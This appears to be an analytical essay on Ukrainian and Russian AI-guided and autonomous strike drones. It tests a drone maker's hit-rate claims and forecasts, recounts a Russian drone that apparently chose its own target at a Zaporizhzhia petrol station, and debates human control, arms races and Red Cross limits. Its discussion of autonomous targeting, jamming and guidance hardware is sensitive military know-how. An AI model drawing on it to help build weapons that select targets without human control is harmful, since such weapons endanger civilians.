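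A drone that returns from each flight with probability *s* makes 1/(1 − *s*) flights on average, including the one on which it is lost. It averages ten flights if it returns 90% of the time, five at 80%, and two at 50%. Azhnyuk gave no loss rate. Part of the gain from reuse comes from dropping bombs instead of crashing, which doesn't require full autonomy. With TFL-2, a pilot takes back control after the bomb is dropped and flies the drone home.

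Suppose, more realistically, that an autonomous bomber succeeds on 80% of its flights and returns from 80% of them. It would average four hits before it was lost, against 0.2 for a one-way drone with a 20% hit rate. That is 20 times as many hits per drone, or about nine times as many if the one-way drone hits as often as Jajcay's team did, at 43%. Azhnyuk estimates that the parts for full autonomy cost hundreds of dollars, which could roughly double the price of the drone. The bomber would then score about five to ten times as many hits for the same money, which would still be a very good reason to buy it. No one has published the numbers needed to replace these assumptions.

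Azhnyuk could answer that an average baseline hides the missions for which autonomy matters most. On a long flight through heavy jamming, a piloted radio drone might succeed once in fifty attempts. Kordon's daily counts imply that Russian FPV drones did no better than that against his corps. A tenfold gain from 2% requires a success rate of only 20%, which is easy to believe. An infantry squad with drones but no pilot has a baseline of zero. These cases support using full autonomy to do what piloted drones can't, but they don't justify applying a factor of ten to every mission, let alone multiplying it by 1,000.

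His company has been far more cautious. A representative told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that AI will not replace operators in the next two to three years but will greatly reduce their workload. Within five to ten years, it may carry out "certain standardized missions" independently. The company recommended investing in autonomy while continuing to train operators, which is sensible because the army can't wait five years for drones that can do this.

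### His forecasts against events

Azhnyuk has made two forecasts specific enough to check. In July 2025, he said in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* that he expected to see "singular demos" of full autonomy by the end of that year. In September, he said that most frontline drones would have guidance like his within six to nine months, or by June 2026.

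Azhnyuk's first forecast, of fully autonomous missions, may have come true, but the public evidence is incomplete. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a report that around mid-2024 ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked with no human input in the final decision. If the report is accurate, drones had already done the most contentious part of full autonomy a year before he made the forecast. His definition also includes take-off, navigation and, for a bomber, the flight home. In April 2026 he said that fully autonomous missions were already happening. A month later Kyrylo Budanov, head of Ukraine's Presidential Office, spoke only of prototypes of "smart" autonomous drones, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Smart autonomous drones will define future wars* (2026). When The Fourth Law showed its own drone to NPR in October 2026, a pilot flew it with a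 control stick and chose the target, and the software took over only after locking on.

The second forecast was almost certainly too optimistic. CSIS reports that in 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million built that year. At the 2026 production target of 7 million FPV drones, more than 290,000 a month would have to be guided to make up a majority.

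Adoption grew quickly. AI guidance reached short-range FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and larger fixed-wing drones in 2026, according to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026). In July 2026, another drone model with TFL-1, made by TAF Industries, gained official approval, according to 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026). Stanislavova reports that by December more than 70 Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's guidance, up from the about 30 that Ukraine's Arms Monitor had counted earlier.

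A unit flying ten guided drones counts the same in such totals as one flying ten thousand. The Fourth Law and Odd Systems also said in December that they could not make enough to meet demand. In September, 70% of the National Guard's drones were fibre-optic. Such drones can carry guidance too, but they need it much less. Unless a large share of them carried it, most of the Guard's drones had no AI guidance three months after Azhnyuk's deadline. Axe's view that AI has largely solved the jamming problem is also hard to reconcile with so many units still buying cable.

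### Beyond the reach of the cable

The case for autonomy is stronger beyond the practical range of fibre. What Ukrainians call middle-strike drones attack roads and supply convoys up to about 150 miles (240 km) behind the front, several times the length of the longest cables. Axe says Ukraine makes tens of thousands of these drones a year, and that those with AI targeting began hitting Russian convoys relentlessly in spring 2026.

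One of the best known is the Hornet, made by Swift Beat (now Perennial Autonomy), a company founded by Eric Schmidt. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that it can apparently pilot itself over Russian-occupied territory. Swift Beat also makes a smaller drone, the Bumblebee. Soldiers of the Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that it could pick out a particular target, lock on and strike, with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). Swift Beat's success supports Azhnyuk's general argument without relying on his sales figures, although Schmidt is hardly neutral either.

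President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine's strikes beyond 20 km quadrupled between February and April 2026. Better guidance probably helped, but having more drones would also increase strikes, and the total doesn't separate strikes by guided drones from others. The guided drones were also not fully autonomous; in June, 24 Канал's *Це питання часу* (2026) reported that developers called the autonomy of middle-strike drones partial. A speaker in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* credits better use of drones with part of Ukraine's recovery at the front, but gives more credit to combining drones with infantry and artillery.

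Russia is adapting as well. In July 2025 Azhnyuk thought its developers were about a year behind his company. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, and LB.ua reports that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had used AI to choose its target. CSIS had already warned that Ukrainian developers would have to keep retraining their target recognition software as Russian decoys and camouflage changed. Ukraine's new drones may therefore be a large improvement on its older ones but give it a much smaller advantage over Russia.

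## The dispute over human control in 2026

With terminal guidance, a pilot still chooses the drone's target. By 2026 both Russia and Ukraine were testing drones that choose their own targets, which is the third of Azhnyuk's five levels of autonomy. He thinks it is right to build them, and explained why in his April interview with Latent Space.

### The wolf in the forest

Azhnyuk begins his case with the invasion, citing the terror at Bucha, the abducted children and the rapes. He concludes that it would be immoral for Ukrainians not to fight back. He says his company is "just passing the ammunition" to the soldiers.

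The hosts did not object to arming Ukraine, but asked Azhnyuk what would happen once he sold the technology to others. He answered that every technology raises this question. A knife can be used for surgery or murder, and anyone in Russia or North Korea can use a large language model. He accepted that a maker has "some responsibility", but said the maker must either work out every consequence in advance or build what will save lives now and deal with unwanted uses later. He thought the first approach would suit a world with a single government, where a city could study all the effects of building over a park. He argued that Ukraine has to take the second, comparing it to someone facing a wolf in a forest who must deal with the wolf before consulting Greenpeace.

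This argument depends mostly on the emergency Ukraine faces. People can misuse both nerve gas and knives, but governments ban only nerve gas because it can do far more harm. The emergency is a good reason to arm Ukraine now, but the hosts had asked about later customers, who may not face one. Other makers set stricter limits. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the US Defense Department fell out publicly with the AI company Anthropic in 2026, allegedly because Anthropic would not allow its systems in weapons that select their final targets without a human.

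### The comparison with artillery

When Azhnyuk described a fully autonomous mission, one host asked whether it meant no human made a decision. Azhnyuk said that a human makes the decision at the start, as with artillery, where nobody stops a shell 500 metres from the target to ask whether it should strike.

The comparison with artillery suits terminal guidance well, since the pilot has chosen a specific target, such as a truck, while an artillery crew often knows less about what it is firing at.

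The comparison with artillery suits the later levels of autonomy less well. A gunner chooses a point on the map, and an ordinary shell lands near it whatever is there. A soldier who launches a drone that picks its own target chooses an area and a kind of target, without knowing which object the drone will attack or exactly when. The drone may still be searching if a farmer drives a tractor into the area ten minutes later, long after a shell would have landed.

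Azhnyuk could reply that some artillery shells also select their own targets. The Franco-Swedish BONUS shell releases two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles as they fall, and the treaty banning cluster munitions exempts weapons of this type. But their search lasts only seconds and covers at most 32,000 square metres, or four to five football pitches. A drone searching a square five kilometres on each side would cover nearly 800 times that area. The more ground a drone covers and the longer it flies, the less the person who launched it can know about what it will encounter.

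A human decision can also involve very little thought. In the same interview, Azhnyuk said that military AI had, in his view, already reached the point where a system sifts the data, lists 1,027 targets and prompts an officer to press OK. Thinking about each target for ten seconds would take almost three hours. Pressing OK takes a second, and that too is a human decision "at some point". Amnesty International and Access Now, in a joint statement that Yildirim quotes, say that targeting at such speed and scale arguably cannot respect the laws of war, which require armies to tell civilians from combatants and to take precautions. They were writing about language models that propose targets to commanders. Thousands of drones that each pick a target would raise the same problem, and an officer would not even have a list to approve.

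### Would AI weapons do less unintended harm?

One of the hosts, who had worked with machine learning, asked what would happen if fog rolled in and a drone attacked the wrong thing. Azhnyuk compared drones with mortars, which he said could miss by about half a kilometre. He predicted that within five to ten years it will be immoral to use weapons without AI, because such weapons will be more likely to cause unintended damage. He expects people to think the same about driving a car by hand on a public road.

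Half a kilometre is several times the usual error of a modern mortar, though a guided drone is still far more accurate. But the host had asked about choosing the wrong target, and an accurate drone can still hit a bus if it selects one as its target. The comparison with mortars also favours autonomous drones, because they would often replace piloted FPV drones, whose pilots can turn away at the last moment if they see a child, provided the video link holds.

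Azhnyuk's own figures support a better argument. If guidance raises the hit rate from 20% to 71%, a unit launches 1.4 drones per hit instead of five, so fewer fall in the wrong place. Even if each guided launch were three and a half times as likely to cause an accident, the unintended harm per hit would not rise.

How often a drone picks the wrong target depends heavily on where it is. Suppose the software recognises a share *d* of military vehicles and mistakes a share *f* of civilian vehicles for military ones. In an area with *m* military and *c* civilian vehicles, the share of its chosen targets that are civilian is

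*fc* ÷ (*fc* + *dm*)

If the software targets 90% of the military vehicles it encounters (*d*) and 1% of the civilian ones (*f*), about one target in 9,000 would be civilian on an emptied front with 100 military vehicles for every civilian one. In a town with the proportions reversed, more than half the targets would be civilian with the same rates.

Azhnyuk concedes much of this. He told Latent Space that there are virtually no civilians close to the front line, but that an operation against terrorists among civilians carries "a different level of responsibility". He also said that AI systems can make wrong decisions, including about soldiers on their own side, and that more complex behaviour brings more rare situations and more ways to go wrong.

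Azhnyuk's concession about civilians matters more than he seems to allow. Autonomy is most useful far behind the front, on supply roads that local civilians also use. Close to the front, where a mistaken choice of target is least likely to kill a civilian, the army can often use drones that a pilot controls through a cable instead.

A bad software update can also give every drone the same fault overnight. Researchers can count car crashes per million kilometres, but armies don't publish how many civilians each weapon harms per thousand launches. Drone software also faces an enemy trying to fool it. Azhnyuk's prediction may come true, but confirming it would require such records of civilian harm.

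### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

A Russian Molniya drone killed three people on 6 July 2026: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

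A New York Times investigation, summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), gives the fullest account of the evidence. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Inside them, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the minicomputer in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted. Experts could therefore see the terrain images that kept the drone on course, and code showing which kinds of objects it would recognise and attack.

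They inferred from this that the operator sent the drone to a particular petrol station and the software picked out a target there on the approach, apparently propane tanks. The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get round a building and exploded nearby.

The findings come from Ukrainian officials and from experts who examined the wreckage, and Russia has not acknowledged the attack. The reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that no pilot was steering by radio. The claim that the software chose the tanks depends more on the experts' reading of the code.

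If they are right, the drone did most of what Azhnyuk means by full autonomy. The attack also fits his account of human responsibility, because a person decided at the beginning to send an armed drone to a petrol station in a city. Better recognition of propane tanks would not have protected the customers, and a direct hit on the tanks might have killed more of them. The greater precision Azhnyuk claims could reduce unintended harm, but it would not protect people whom an attacker is willing to kill.

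The crash counts against the technology, though one crash can't establish a rate. A pilot with clear video might have avoided the building, or seen people and called off the attack. But pilots don't always spare civilians, and United Nations investigators found in 2025 that Russian operators in the Kherson region had used live video to hunt them. Without a link, nobody could have called off the drone that crashed.

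### If the other side does it first

Finally, Azhnyuk argued that if an adversary's AI let it act a thousand times faster, a country would have to catch up. He said that thinking about safety is very important but "should not slow you down", because a dead person can't think about the ethics of war.

This argument is conditional, and Azhnyuk estimated that Ukraine was still defending a lead in 2025. The condition looks more realistic now that Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous AI drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, according to Meduza.

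Russia can make the same argument. Ukraine has been testing systems that select their own targets in occupied Crimea, and a Russian engineer could cite those tests as a reason not to let safety slow the work. President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* recounts that in 2023 a Ukrainian National Guard pilot with the call sign Lexus predicted the race and compared it to the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

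Azhnyuk's practical case for autonomy doesn't depend on an arms race, and Ukraine may not fit the textbook model of one. In that model, each side would most like to be the only one with the weapon, but would rather that neither had it than that both did. Each gains by building it whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had agreed to abstain. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and, by Azhnyuk's account, too few pilots, so it might prefer a war in which both sides have autonomous drones to one in which neither does. In that case, it would want them even if Russia promised to build none.

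Azhnyuk's case for urgency depends on the race to develop autonomous drones, but the race supports less than he suggests, because an army can develop a system as fast as possible and still restrict where its soldiers may use it. If Ukraine allowed drones to choose targets only in areas that civilians have left, it would give up little at the front itself. It would give up much more on the supply roads, where commanders would have to weigh the lost strikes against the danger to civilians.

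### Fedorov, Zelensky and the critics

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister for the first half of 2026, went further than Azhnyuk. In May, Kramer quoted him in *Enter the killer robots* as saying that "only autonomous weapons can ensure" the world's security and that countries possessing them "will be protected", as with nuclear weapons. Fedorov expects machines to do all the fighting eventually, with no people left in the kill zone. He said the risks "are not as high as you think", and his aides added that for now the AI mostly identifies equipment, not soldiers.

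Azhnyuk's nuclear comparison is weak. Nuclear weapons protect their owners partly because few countries can make them, but resellers around the world sell the computer used in the Zaporizhzhia drones. Nvidia told the New York Times, which The Insider cites, that it can't track each unit.

Fedorov's opponents in the army had practical objections. Some commanders told Kramer that talk of a rapid shift to unmanned battle ignored the reality of muddy trenches. The open quarrel in spring 2026 was over an armoured assault near Pokrovsk. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Fedorov out as Ukraine's defense minister in major government shake-up* that President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed Fedorov in July after six months in office. His successor, Yevhen Khmara, had overseen the security service's long-range operations, according to Orlova (2026) in *Former SBU Special Forces Chief Takes Over Ukraine's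 Defense Ministry*.

Zelensky endorsed Fedorov's strategy of using drones to force Russia into a settlement. But at the United Nations in September 2025, he warned that AI had made the current arms race the most destructive in history, and said global rules for AI in weapons were as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear arms. Bondar said that Ukraine's own white paper on military AI has no legal force, and that it contains promises both not to limit military AI and to comply with international law, which she thought contradictory.

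Amy McAuliffe, a former US intelligence official, sees the same battlefield pressures as Azhnyuk but worries that the incentives to deploy fully autonomous drones will "completely push aside human targeting" (McAuliffe, 2026, *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*).

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects the user can't sufficiently predict. It objects to leaving decisions about life and death to software and sensors. It would allow other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where there are no civilians. It also wants the area and duration of an attack to be limited, and a human to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off.

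The Fourth Law says that international rules on military AI help its work rather than hinder it. Some of the Red Cross rules would fit Azhnyuk's distinction between a front line emptied of civilians and places where civilians remain. Others would severely restrict his plans. His fully autonomous bomber looks for "the bad guys", who are people. Its main advantage is that it can work without a radio link, but then nobody could switch it off in flight.

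Enforcement would also be difficult, because a drone that waits for a pilot's approval can look identical from the outside to one that doesn't. To tell the difference, investigators in Zaporizhzhia needed the wreckage and a computer that the Russians had failed to encrypt.
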